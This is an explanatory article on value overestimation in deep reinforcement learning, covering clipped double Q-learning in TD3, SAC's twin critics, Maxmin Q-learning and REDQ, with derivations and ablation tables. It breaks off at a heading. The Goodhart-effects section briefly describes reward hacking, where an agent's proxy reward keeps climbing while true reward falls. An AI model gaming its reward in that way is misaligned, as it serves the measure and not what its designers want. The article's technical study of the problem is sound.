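# Clipped Double Q-Learning and Pessimistic Ensembles Against Value Overestimation in Deep Reinforcement Learning

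## Why does an agent overestimate the value of its own actions?

Reinforcement-learning agents are programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. Most learn to predict how much reward each action will bring, and then favour the actions with the highest predictions. Some predictions are too high by accident, so the agent picks overestimated actions more often than it should. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced clipped double Q-learning, which trains two predictors and learns from the lower of their predictions, as part of an algorithm named TD3. Later methods train larger groups of predictors (ensembles) and act on the lowest prediction or another deliberately low one, a practice called pessimism.

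By 1993, researchers had begun to combine reinforcement learning with neural networks, and the combination often failed for no clear reason. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, traced many of those failures to systematic overestimation of value, a problem that predates these remedies.

### The parts of an agent

At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r (a single number) and arrives in a new state s′. In Hopper, a standard test task with a simulated one-legged robot, the state holds the positions and speeds of the robot's joints, the action is a set of forces on those joints, and the reward grows with forward speed.

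The agent's goal is a high return, the sum of all future rewards with later rewards counting for less. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number just below 1, once for every step into the future. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value.

A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The Q-function of a policy gives the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. The agent has to learn an approximation of this function, called the critic, which is usually a neural network. In many agents the policy is a second neural network, the actor, trained to choose actions to which the critic assigns high values.

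A critic could learn by waiting for each attempt at the task to end and adding up the rewards. Most learn from single steps instead, by means of the Bellman equation: the value of an action equals the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of what follows. This gives the Bellman target, the number towards which training moves the critic's estimate for (s, a):

y = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action that the agent would take in the next state. In Q-learning, an algorithm for tasks with a fixed list of possible actions, a′ is the action with the highest estimate, so the target becomes r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). Hopper has no such list because forces vary continuously. Actor-critic methods handle such tasks by having the actor choose a′. In both cases the critic learns partly from its own estimates, which is called bootstrapping.

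A replay buffer and a target network make this training workable. The replay buffer stores past steps, and training draws random batches from it, so each step is used many times. The target network is a slightly outdated copy of the critic that computes the target, which keeps the target from shifting with every update.

### Why the highest of several noisy estimates is too high

Suppose that in the next state the critic's estimate for each action is the true value plus an error, Q̂(s′, a′) = Q(s′, a′) + e(a′), and that the error averages zero for every action. No single estimate is biased. Let b be the action that is truly best. Since b is one of the candidates, the highest estimate can never be below the estimate for b:

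max Q̂(s′, a′) ≥ Q̂(s′, b)

Now average both sides over the errors, writing E for the average. The error on b averages zero, so the right-hand side becomes Q(s′, b), which is the true maximum. Hence

E[max Q̂(s′, a′)] ≥ max Q(s′, a′)

The two sides are equal only if b always has the highest estimate. If the errors are large enough that another action's estimate sometimes exceeds b's, the highest estimate is too high on average. This holds even if the errors are not independent.

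Suppose a state has ten actions, each with a true value of 0, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. Q-learning uses that highest estimate in its target, so it overestimates the value of the chosen action by about 1.54 on average.

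The size of the overestimation depends on the number of actions and the distribution of the errors. Thrun and Schwartz showed that when all n actions have the same true value and the errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε, the target is too high by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. The table compares this case, with ε = 1 and before discounting, to the example's normally distributed errors.

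| Number of equally good actions | Average overestimate, normal errors | Average overestimate, uniform errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.90 |

The bias is largest when all actions have equal true values, and it vanishes when one action is so much better than the rest that no error can close the gap. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more overestimation in fine-grained navigation, where many movements lead to about equally good places, than in board games, where few moves are good. Having more actions also increases the bias. *QSIM* (2026), which studies teams of agents that learn together, derives an upper bound on the bias that grows with the square root of the number of agents, because each added agent multiplies the number of joint actions.

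*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same bias in decision analysis. When analysts choose the alternative with the highest estimated value, it tends to be worth less than they estimated. The bias is related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the prize's value.

Estimation errors can cause overestimation whatever their source. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) proved that if m actions have equal true values, the errors across them sum to zero and the mean squared error is C, then the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and C = 1, this minimum is 1/3, while normal errors give an average overestimate of 1.54. The same paper also fitted polynomials to noiseless samples of the values of ten actions, and the highest estimate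 still exceeded the true value at almost every state. A more flexible polynomial passed through every sample but had larger errors between them, so a bigger network does not by itself prevent overestimation.

*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) isolated the role of the maximum by adding zero-mean noise to the estimates inside the target. The learned values settled above the optimal ones when the target used the maximum over actions, but the noise cancelled and had little effect when the target used the average over the actions that the policy would take.

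### The same bias without an explicit maximum

An actor-critic agent never computes a maximum over actions, but it still overestimates their value because training the actor is itself a search for actions with high estimates. The actor's update follows the critic's gradient, the direction in which a small change in the action raises the critic's estimate fastest. To prove that this leads to overestimation, Fujimoto and colleagues compared two hypothetical updates of the same actor, both very small and equal in size. One follows the gradient of the learned critic, and the other follows the gradient of the true Q-function, which a real agent does not have.

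1. The first update climbs the critic as steeply as possible. The critic therefore rates the resulting actor at least as highly as it rates the actor from the second update.
2. The second update climbs the true value as steeply as possible. In truth, therefore, the actor from the second update is at least as good as the actor from the first.
3. Assume that the critic does not, on average, underrate the actor from the second update.
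4. Then the critic's rating of the first actor is at least its rating of the second (step 1), which is at least the second actor's true value (step 3), which is at least the first actor's true value (step 2). The critic overestimates the actor that training really produces.

The argument depends on step 3, because a critic that already underestimates by enough can offset the effect. The clipped minimum later relies on this gap. The proof also covers only small steps and assumes that the two updates have equal length, though Fujimoto and colleagues show that the result holds without equal lengths under a somewhat stricter assumption about the critic's average accuracy.

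They then checked whether the effect occurs in practice, using DDPG, a leading actor-critic algorithm of the time. They trained it on Hopper and its two-legged counterpart, Walker2d, and compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return over 1,000 runs of the current policy. The estimates were clearly too high on both tasks.

The same mechanism appears in newer kinds of policy. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies policies that build an action by gradually reshaping random noise, and steers that process with the critic's gradient. One way of computing the gradient evaluates the critic at actions unlike any in the training data. Of all the methods compared, this one produced the actions with the highest critic ratings, but those actions also lay farthest from the data, and the agent performed poorly.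 The critic had not been trained in that region, so its gradient there was largely an artefact.

Critic errors do more harm when the policy relies more heavily on the critic. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) considers policies that shift a base policy's probability towards actions the critic rates highly, with strength β. If the critic's error is at most ε on any action, the bound on how far the policy can be from the one an accurate critic would produce grows exponentially with βε. A low β limits the harm from critic errors, but also limits how much the policy can learn from an accurate critic. The success rates of two methods with a fixed β collapsed on Robomimic, a set of robot-manipulation tasks.

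### How an error reaches other states

Bootstrapping spreads this error to earlier states. Suppose an action one step earlier earns no reward and leads to the state with the ten worthless actions. Its target averages 0.99 × 1.54, or about 1.52, although its true value is 0. If the earlier state also offers ten such actions, each with a fresh error of the same size, the highest estimate there averages 1.52 + 1.54 = 3.06, and the next target back is about 3.03. If every state were like this one and the errors never shrank, the overestimate in the target would level off at 0.99 × 1.54 / (1 − 0.99), or about 152, in an environment that contains no reward at all. Real agents tend to overestimate less because errors usually shrink with training and actions usually differ in value, but a discount factor close to 1 does little to limit the buildup.

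In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt (2010) had a Q-learning agent play roulette, choosing between 170 one-dollar bets, which lose about five cents each on average, and walking away, which is worth exactly zero. Every bet leads back to the same table, so each overestimate raises the next target. After 100,000 rounds of updates to all 171 actions, with a discount factor of 0.95, the agent valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A step size that shrank more slowly brought this down to about $9.60, still far too high for a bet that loses money. Thrun and Schwartz found similar overestimation with function approximators. In a simulated robot task whose largest possible reward was 1, one of their networks often learned values that were too high by 10 or more.

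A neural-network critic never satisfies the Bellman equation exactly. For each state and action, a residual δ remains, equal to the target minus the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues unrolled the equation over time and found that the critic's estimate equals the expected discounted sum of r − δ, whereas the true value is the expected discounted sum of the rewards r alone. If the estimate exceeds its target by only 0.1 at every step, the total overestimate with γ = 0.99 is 10.

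In actor-critic methods, overestimation can reinforce itself. When the critic overestimates an action's value, the actor shifts towards that action. The targets for earlier states then use the inflated estimate, so their values rise too, and the next actor update responds to those values. Real experience counteracts this, since trying an overrated action reveals its true reward. But each update corrects the critic only on a small sample of stored steps, which gives no guarantee about its errors elsewhere.

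Fujimoto and colleagues separated the effects of the two halves of this loop on Hopper. With a fixed policy, the value estimates settled at similar levels with or without a slow-moving target network, though they fluctuated more without one. When the policy kept learning from the current critic, the estimates diverged if the target network was updated too quickly. Bootstrapping therefore led to divergence on this task only when combined with an actor that kept seeking high estimates.

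*Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) separately bounds how fast Q-learning's positive errors (estimates too high) and negative errors (estimates too low) shrink, for problems small enough to store every value in a table. The bound for positive errors can shrink more slowly because the maximum selects positive errors and passes them on. A difference between upper bounds does not prove that the errors themselves shrink at different rates, but Lee also constructed examples in which positive errors do linger, and found the same pattern in ten runs of a standard textbook problem.

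### Uneven errors do the harm

Overestimation doesn't change which action the agent picks if the error is the same for every action. Suppose one action is worth 1.0 and another 0.9. If the critic overestimates both by 50, the agent still picks the first. If it overestimates only the second by 0.2, the agent picks the second, even though the average error is much smaller. A constant error also doesn't change the update direction for an actor that follows the critic's gradient, because a constant has no slope.

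In practice the errors are seldom uniform. In the roulette experiment, the overestimates for the 170 bets agreed to within four cents, but the value of walking away stayed at zero. Every bet was overrated by more than $22 relative to walking away, so an agent following those estimates would keep betting forever.

Thrun and Schwartz calculated how little unevenness in the overestimates is enough to make Q-learning fail. They considered an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing before. Along the best path, the values should rise with every step towards the goal, but for a distant goal the rise per step is small. If the estimate at the start of the path is too high while the rest are correct, staying put can look better than moving on. For a goal 60 steps away and five actions per state, they found that Q-learning should be expected to fail, whatever the discount factor,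 unless the critic's errors stay below 0.0094. The calculation assumes the least favourable case, with all five actions equally good, so this threshold marks where failure becomes likely in that case and is a poor guide to typical tasks.

Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN, a Q-learning agent with a neural-network critic that had reached human-level scores on many Atari games, overestimated values in all 49 of the games they tested. In Pong it still played optimally, with values only slightly too high. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell just as the estimates shot up during training. Learning became much more stable when they changed only the formula for the target to reduce overestimation. This is good evidence that overestimation caused the drop in scores, rather than another factor such as the general instability of training neural networks on their own estimates.

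The average error is therefore an incomplete measure of a critic's quality. In *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran the current policy, compared the critic's estimate with the actual return at every step, and reported both the mean and the spread of the differences. They argue that the spread matters just as much as the mean, and that a nearly uniform bias can be better than one that is small on average but very uneven.

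Overestimation differs from the deliberate optimism that some agents use to explore. Those agents give a bonus to actions they know little about, try them, and drop the bonus as they learn. Overestimation arises after the critic's updates and affects whichever actions happen to have errors in their favour, and nothing marks those estimates as doubtful.

### Goodhart effects

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar form, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies it to AI benchmarks. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising a measure makes it less reliable. An actor produces one when it learns to choose actions that its critic overvalues.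 Reward proxies, measurable stand-ins for what designers want, can also produce this effect. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes the typical curve, in which the true reward first rises with the proxy and then falls while the proxy keeps climbing. A proxy can also be the wrong objective from the outset, which is a different problem from being a noisy estimate of the right one.

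## How does clipped double Q-learning work, and what did TD3 show?

Overestimation arises when the same estimate is used both to select an action and to evaluate it. Two earlier algorithms used one estimate to select the action and another to evaluate it. Clipped double Q-learning was developed because those algorithms did not work well in actor-critic agents.

### Choosing with one estimate and scoring with another

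Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two tables of estimates, A and B. For each step of experience the agent picks one table at random and updates only that one. When it updates A, it finds the action a* that A rates highest in the next state, but takes B's value for that action:

y = r + γ · Q_B(s′, a*)

When it updates B, the tables swap roles. Because A and B learn from separate experience, the luck that made A overrate a* doesn't affect B. In the earlier example of ten actions whose true value is 0, the highest of A's estimates averages 1.54, while B's estimate of the same action averages 0. Van Hasselt argued that splitting the experience doesn't make the algorithm less data-efficient, because the agent can still use both tables when it acts.

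B's score for a* is unbiased, but a* may not be the best action, so the score can underestimate the best action's value. Van Hasselt proved that the double estimate is never too high on average, and that it is too low on average whenever A sometimes picks an inferior action. In the roulette experiment, double Q-learning's values approached the true ones much faster than Q-learning's did, with no significant underestimation. In a small grid world where each step gives a reward of −12 or +10 at random, double Q-learning earned far more reward per step than Q-learning, although after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting state's value was hardly more accurate.

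### Double DQN and its borrowed second estimate

In 2016 van Hasselt and colleagues adapted double Q-learning to DQN with as small a change as they could. Double DQN picks the next action with the current critic and scores it with the target network. DQN already has both networks, so no extra one is needed. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score over 49 Atari games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. Results varied by game, with Road Runner rising from 233% to 617% and Centipede falling from 63% to 21%.

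Double DQN's weakness is that the target network, which is meant to provide a check on the critic, is an old copy of it. Just after each time the critic is copied, the two networks are identical, so Double DQN's target is the same as DQN's. Partly for this reason, Van Hasselt and colleagues tripled the interval between copies in a tuned version of the agent.

In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in all but one of 57 Atari games. They then trained two value functions, each on its own batches and each using the other to score its chosen actions, as in the 2010 algorithm. Overestimation fell in 42 games and scores rose in 47. The two functions shared most of one network. Giving each its own network reduced overestimation further, often causing underestimation, but lowered the average gain over Double DQN from 31% to 23%. Also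 giving each its own replay buffer reduced overestimation again but made the agent perform much worse. Making the two functions more independent lowers the bias, but it also seems to make the networks harder to train.

### Why neither method was enough for an actor-critic agent

Fujimoto and colleagues built actor-critic versions of both methods. In the Double DQN version, the current actor picks the next action and the target critic estimates its value. Because the actor changes slowly, the current and target networks stayed too similar to give independent value estimates, and the agent overestimated values about as much as DDPG did.

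The double Q-learning version has two actors and two critics. Actor 1 learns from critic 1 and actor 2 from critic 2, and each critic's target uses the other critic's score. This reduced overestimation without removing it. The critics learn from the same replay buffer and each is used in the other's targets, so their errors are not independent. In some states critic 2 gives actor 1's action an even higher score than critic 1 does, so using critic 2's score makes the overestimate worse.

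Fujimoto and colleagues therefore added a cap. Critic 1 tends to overrate its own actor's action. Its estimate can thus serve as a rough upper bound on the true value, and any score from critic 2 above that bound is suspect. Capping critic 2's score at critic 1's amounts to taking the smaller of the two:

y = r + γ · min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

Q₁ and Q₂ are the target copies of the two critics. To save computation, Fujimoto and colleagues kept a single actor, trained on critic 1, and trained both critics towards this one target. The target is lower than critic 1 alone would produce if critic 2 gives the lower score, and otherwise the same.

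Nagarajan and colleagues point out that clipped double Q-learning differs considerably from double Q-learning. The two critics share one target, evaluate the same action and train on the same batches, so any differences between them come only from their random initial weights.

### One update, worked through

Suppose an action brings a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the true value of the next action is 10. Critic 1 estimates that value as 13 and critic 2 estimates it as 9.

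| Value used for the next action | Target | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 alone: 13 | 1 + 0.99 × 13 = 13.87 | +2.97 |
| Minimum: 9 | 1 + 0.99 × 9 = 9.91 | −0.99 |
| True value: 10 | 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9 | 0 |

Both critics then move towards the target of 9.91, which is 0.99 too low. Critic 1 alone would have given a target 2.97 too high, and averaging the critics would have given 11.89, which is 0.99 too high.

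How well the minimum works on average depends on how independent the critics' errors are. In the earlier example, a state has ten equally good actions, and each critic's errors have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent takes the action that critic 1 rates highest, and the table gives the average error of each way of scoring that action.

| Correlation between the critics' errors | Critic 1's score | Critic 2's score | Minimum |
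|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.54 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 1 (identical) | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.54 |

With independent errors, the minimum is almost unbiased here, because critic 1 nearly always gives its top-rated action a higher value than critic 2 does. When the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the minimum removes a little over half of the overestimate, and when they are identical, it removes none.

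Taking the minimum can also underestimate the value. If neither critic's errors influenced the choice of action, two independent scores are each correct on average, but the smaller one averages 0.56 below the truth. The correction is therefore appropriate when the actor is exploiting errors in critic 1, and too large otherwise.

### The minimum as a penalty on disagreement

Two numbers lie equally far from their average, one above and one below, and that distance is half the gap between them. The smaller number is therefore the average minus half the gap:

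min(Q₁, Q₂) = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − |Q₁ − Q₂|/2

For the critics in the worked update, this is 11 − 2 = 9. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this identity to treat clipping as one setting of an adjustable penalty, which allows larger ensembles and other amounts of pessimism. Methods in offline reinforcement learning theory often subtract an uncertainty term from each value estimate. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to that theory, interprets half the gap between the critics as a rough version of this term.

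However, disagreement between the critics is only a proxy for their error. *RE-SAC* (2026), a study of ensemble methods for controlling bus fleets, splits the error of the minimum into the error of the critics' average and a penalty for disagreement. The penalty doesn't grow when noise moves both critics together. If both critics estimate 13 and the true value is 10, the penalty is zero and the full error of 3 enters the target.

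Fujimoto and colleagues argued that the penalty should also steer the actor towards states whose values the critics estimate more reliably. The expected minimum of several noisy estimates falls as the noise grows, so if two states have the same true value, the one with more reliable estimates gets the higher target.

They also proved that the method finds the optimal values in a finite problem where the critics are tables, under standard conditions such as trying every action in every state infinitely often. Each update moves both tables' estimates the same fraction α of the way towards the same target, which multiplies the gap between them by 1 − α. At α = 0.1, a gap of 4 falls to about 1.4 after ten updates. As the gap shrinks to zero, so does the penalty from taking the minimum, and the method approaches ordinary Q-learning, which converges. The proof does not extend to neural networks,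 because updating one action's value also shifts the estimates for others, so two networks can keep disagreeing about actions that the training batches seldom contain.

### The full TD3 loop

Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient (TD3) adds the clipped minimum and two other changes to DDPG. It repeats the following steps.

1. The actor picks an action. The agent adds a little random noise so that it explores, takes the action and stores the step in the replay buffer.
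2. The agent draws a random batch of 100 stored steps.
3. For each step in the batch, the target copy of the actor picks an action for the next state. The agent adds random noise to this action, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a cap of 0.5 in either direction.
4. Both target critics score the noisy action, and the target is the reward plus the discounted smaller score. If the step ended the attempt in failure, such as a fall, the target is the reward alone.
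5. Both critics move towards the target.
6. On every second pass, the actor moves in the direction that raises critic 1's score, and all the target networks move 0.5% of the way towards their current versions.

The noise in step 3 is target policy smoothing. A critic can have a narrow, false peak at one action, and a deterministic actor can settle on it. Adding noise makes the target reflect the values of a small region around the action, so a narrow peak affects it less. The delay in step 6 gives the critics time to reduce their errors before the actor is updated. Fujimoto and colleagues noted that a longer delay would reduce errors more, but they chose a delay of two because the critics trained only once per step of experience and a longer delay would leave the actor with too few updates.

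### What the experiments found

Fujimoto and colleagues repeated the bias measurement they had made for DDPG and found that the clipped minimum greatly reduced overestimation on Hopper and Walker2d.

The TD3 paper reports an ablation, an experiment that removes or adds one part at a time, to measure how much each part of TD3 contributed to its scores. The ablation used four simulated robots: Hopper, Walker2d, the two-legged runner HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Each figure below is the average return at the end of training, over 10 runs of 1 million steps with different random seeds. "Retuned DDPG" has TD3's network design, settings and exploration but none of its three additions.

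| Agent | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without the clipped minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| TD3 without delayed actor updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| TD3 without target smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| TD3 with double Q-learning instead of the minimum | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
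| TD3 with Double DQN instead of the minimum | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
| Retuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Retuned DDPG with the clipped minimum | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |

Removing the minimum of the two critics reduced TD3's return by about 44% on Hopper and Walker2d and by 80% on Ant. No other single removal reduced return by a comparable amount on Walker2d or Ant. The two older methods recovered little of the loss, although double Q-learning recovered about half of it on Ant.

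In the last two rows, adding only the minimum to retuned DDPG produced most of TD3's gain on Walker2d and Ant but almost none on Hopper, where the minimum helped only in combination with the other changes. On HalfCheetah, adding the minimum alone made the agent worse. The original DDPG scored 3,163 on that task in the same comparison, and most of TD3's advantage over it came from the new network design and settings.

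HalfCheetah is also an exception in the main comparison, where TD3 scored slightly higher without the minimum. The difference of 260 is small next to the standard deviation of 859 between runs in the paper's main results for that task, so it is safer to conclude that clipping made no difference to full TD3 on HalfCheetah.

### One critic against two in SAC

Soft actor-critic (SAC) rewards its actor for varied choices as well as high return. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) adopted TD3's minimum of two critics' estimates and applied it in the actor's update too, whereas TD3's actor follows critic 1 alone. In its experiments, SAC could learn hard tasks with a single critic, including controlling a simulated humanoid, but two critics significantly sped up training, especially on harder tasks.

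*Co-Adaptation of Algorithmic and Implementational Innovations in Inference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Furuta, Kozuno et al., 2021) tests SAC with one critic and with two on six tasks, using 10 seeds each. Episodes in HalfCheetah and Swimmer always run to the time limit, while those in the other four tasks end early if the robot fails, for instance by falling over.

| Task | Ends early on failure | Two critics | One critic |
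|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Yes | 3,013 ± 602 | 1,601 ± 733 |
| Walker2d | Yes | 5,820 ± 411 | 1,888 ± 922 |
| Ant | Yes | 5,532 ± 1,266 | 1,163 ± 1,326 |
| Humanoid | Yes | 8,081 ± 1,149 | 768 ± 215 |
| HalfCheetah | No | 15,254 ± 751 | 15,701 ± 630 |
| Swimmer | No | 114 ± 21 | 143 ± 3 |

The split matches TD3's ablation, in which removing the minimum hurt performance on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant but not on HalfCheetah. Furuta and colleagues suggest that a single critic's overestimates make the agent explore more. Bold exploration does little harm, and may even help, where no mistake ends the attempt, but on Hopper a reckless action can end the attempt and forfeit all later reward.

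They offer this as a hypothesis, and six tasks are too few to settle it. One critic's advantage on HalfCheetah is within the spread between runs, so only Swimmer shows a clear gain from using one critic. The tasks differ in other ways that might matter, such as the number of joints, so a direct test would switch early termination on and off within a single task. The Humanoid result also seems at odds with the finding in *Soft Actor-Critic* that one critic could learn a humanoid task, though the two studies used different versions of the task.

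Furuta and colleagues found that clipping helped MPO and AWAC much less consistently than SAC and TD3. SAC and TD3 push the actor along the critic's gradient. MPO and AWAC instead train the actor to imitate actions that a policy has already produced, giving more weight to those with higher estimated values. This gives the actor less opportunity to exploit overestimated values, which may be why it gains less from clipping. AWAC on Humanoid was an exception, where clipping raised the score from 2,738 to 5,243. Furuta and colleagues recommend clipping by default, but say practitioners can omit it for MPO and AWAC or on tasks without early termination.

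### The case for erring low

Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates replaces overestimation with underestimation. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledged this but called underestimation "far preferable" because an actor seeks out overrated actions and avoids underrated ones, so an estimate that is too low has less influence on what the actor learns next.

The argument that underestimation does less harm than overestimation is strongest when the error affects a single action that the actor can avoid. The clipped target can also be too low for the action the actor chooses, and bootstrapping then carries the low value back to earlier states just as it would a high one. The argument therefore depends partly on the underestimates being small, or similar enough across actions to preserve their ranking, which later experiments tested. It remains the standard account in teaching. According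 to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), underestimation may slow the actor's improvement, while overestimation can drive the actor towards actions whose estimated values are falsely high.

### Later use

SAC also adopted the clipped minimum, which spread its use well beyond TD3. Fujimoto and colleagues had compared TD3 with an early version of SAC that lacked the minimum, and TD3 did much better on most tasks. They noted that a newer version with the minimum was competitive with TD3 on most tasks. This suggests that the minimum helped SAC, but the comparison wasn't controlled, because they also trained the early version with fewer updates per step than its designers had used.

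TD3 is still used for robots. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained it on thousands of simulated robots in parallel and transferred one of the resulting policies to a real full-size humanoid. They also compared using the minimum of the two critics' estimates with using the average. Earlier work had found the average better in networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to steady training. FastTD3 doesn't use layer normalisation, and the minimum generally did better across a range of tasks, though Seo and colleagues advise choosing between the two for each task.

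## How is the amount of pessimism chosen?

Clipped double Q-learning fixes the amount of pessimism by taking the minimum of two critics, which equals their average minus half the gap between them. A designer can reduce the pessimism by going back to a single critic or increase it by adding a third critic to the minimum, but there is no setting in between. Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, call the minimum coarse for this reason, and wasteful because it ignores every estimate except the lowest. Other methods combine the estimates differently, and some adjust the amount of pessimism while the agent trains.

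### Taking the minimum over more critics

The simplest change is to add critics. In *Maxmin Q-Learning*, Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) train N critics and use the lowest of their N estimates for each action:

y = r + γ · max over a′ of min(Q₁(s′, a′), …, Q_N(s′, a′))

With one critic (N = 1), the algorithm is ordinary Q-learning. Each extra critic can only lower the minimum, so the target moves from overestimation towards underestimation as N grows. To keep the critics' errors nearly independent, the algorithm updates one randomly chosen critic at a time, each on its own random batch.

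Lan and colleagues calculated the bias for the case that Thrun and Schwartz had studied, with m equally good actions and errors spread uniformly between −ε and ε. The target is too high on average by

γε(1 − 2t), where t is the product of k/(k + 1/N) for k = 1 to m

For one critic, the bias reduces to Thrun and Schwartz's γε(m − 1)/(m + 1), and for a very large ensemble it approaches −γε. With ten actions, ε = 1 and no discounting, the bias is 0.82 for one critic, 0.46 for two, 0.19 for three and almost zero for four.

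Adding critics also affects how noisy the target is. Each critic trains on only part of the data, so it is noisier than a single critic trained on all of it. Lan and colleagues found that the minimum over the critics has lower variance than that single critic only when there are eight or more. With ten actions, however, eight critics give a target that is 0.40 too low. The number of critics, N, controls both the noise and the bias, and the best value for one may be a poor value for the other.

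They also built a small task in which the best amount of pessimism depends on the rewards. The agent can end the episode at once for a reward of 0, or move to a second state with eight actions, all of which give noisy rewards with the same average. Overestimation makes the agent favor the noisy state. When the average reward there was positive, Q-learning learned the best policy fastest and double Q-learning settled on a worse one. When it was negative, double Q-learning learned the best policy fastest.

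### Why the right number depends on the search

An agent that searches more thoroughly for high estimates needs more critics in the minimum. Suppose again that a state has m actions, each with a true value of 0, and that M critics score each action with independent errors from a standard normal distribution. The agent gives each action the lowest of its M scores and takes the action whose lowest score is highest. The median of the chosen action's lowest score can be written in closed form using Φ, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single error is below x.

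1. All M scores of one action exceed x with probability (1 − Φ(x))^M.
2. The winning score is therefore below x with probability [1 − (1 − Φ(x))^M]^m, because every action's lowest score has to be below x.
3. Setting this to one half gives Φ(x) = 1 − (1 − 2^(−1/m))^(1/M), and x is the median.

| Number of actions m | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 | M = 4 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0 | −0.54 | −0.82 | −1.00 | −1.50 |
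| 2 | 0.54 | −0.10 | −0.42 | −0.63 | −1.20 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 0.65 | 0.24 | −0.02 | −0.72 |
| 100 | 2.46 | 1.38 | 0.88 | 0.56 | −0.27 |

The median is zero when the number of critics is M = −log₂(1 − 2^(−1/m)), where m is the number of actions. M is about 1.8 for two actions, 3.9 for ten and 7.2 for a hundred, and each doubling of the number of actions requires roughly one more critic. The formula assumes that the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, but not that they are normal.

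With two critics and ten actions, the median error here is 0.65, whereas the earlier example of TD3's minimum was almost unbiased because critic 1 alone determined the action and critic 2 provided an independent check. Here both critics influence the choice, as in SAC, so the chosen action tends to be one that both overestimate.

A real actor doesn't choose from a list of m actions, but it can be trained more or less to find actions with high Q-values. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of this indirectly by training SAC's critics 20 times for each step of experience. Updating the actor once per step instead of 20 times made the critics' bias lower and steadier.

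### REDQ and the random pair

Chen and colleagues wanted to train critics many times on each step of experience so that an agent could learn from less data. The number of updates per step is called the update-to-data ratio. SAC normally uses a ratio of 1, and raising it to 20 made the critics' errors unstable. Randomized ensembled double Q-learning (REDQ) trains ten critics and takes the minimum over two chosen at random for each update. After collecting 5,000 steps with random actions, it repeats the following.

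1. The actor takes one action, and the agent stores the step in the replay buffer.
2. The agent draws a random batch of 256 stored steps.
3. It picks M = 2 of the N = 10 critics at random.
4. For each step in the batch, the actor samples an action for the next state, and the target copies of the two chosen critics score it. The target is the reward plus the discounted smaller score, with SAC's bonus for varied actions.
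5. All ten critics move towards this one target, and all ten target copies move 0.5% of the way towards their current versions.
6. The agent repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has done 20 updates, with a new batch and a new pair each time. It then updates the actor once, in the direction that raises the average score of all ten critics.

Chen and colleagues proved how N and M affect the target's expected error when the critics are tables. They assume that the errors average zero and are independent, and that every critic draws its errors from the same distribution. Under these conditions:

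- The expected error doesn't depend on N.
- With M = 1 it is never negative, so the target is right or too high.
- It falls, or at least never rises, as M grows.
- If the errors have an upper limit, some value of M makes it negative.

The first result holds because the critics are interchangeable, so a random pair from an ensemble of ten behaves, on average, exactly like a pair from an ensemble of two. The third holds because adding a critic to a minimum cannot raise it. A designer can therefore use M to set the bias and N to reduce the noise in the average that the actor follows. Maxmin cannot do this because its M always equals N.

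The independence assumption fails in practice, as it does for TD3's two critics. Werge, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* that a shared replay buffer probably makes an ensemble's effective size smaller than its nominal size.

### What REDQ's experiments found

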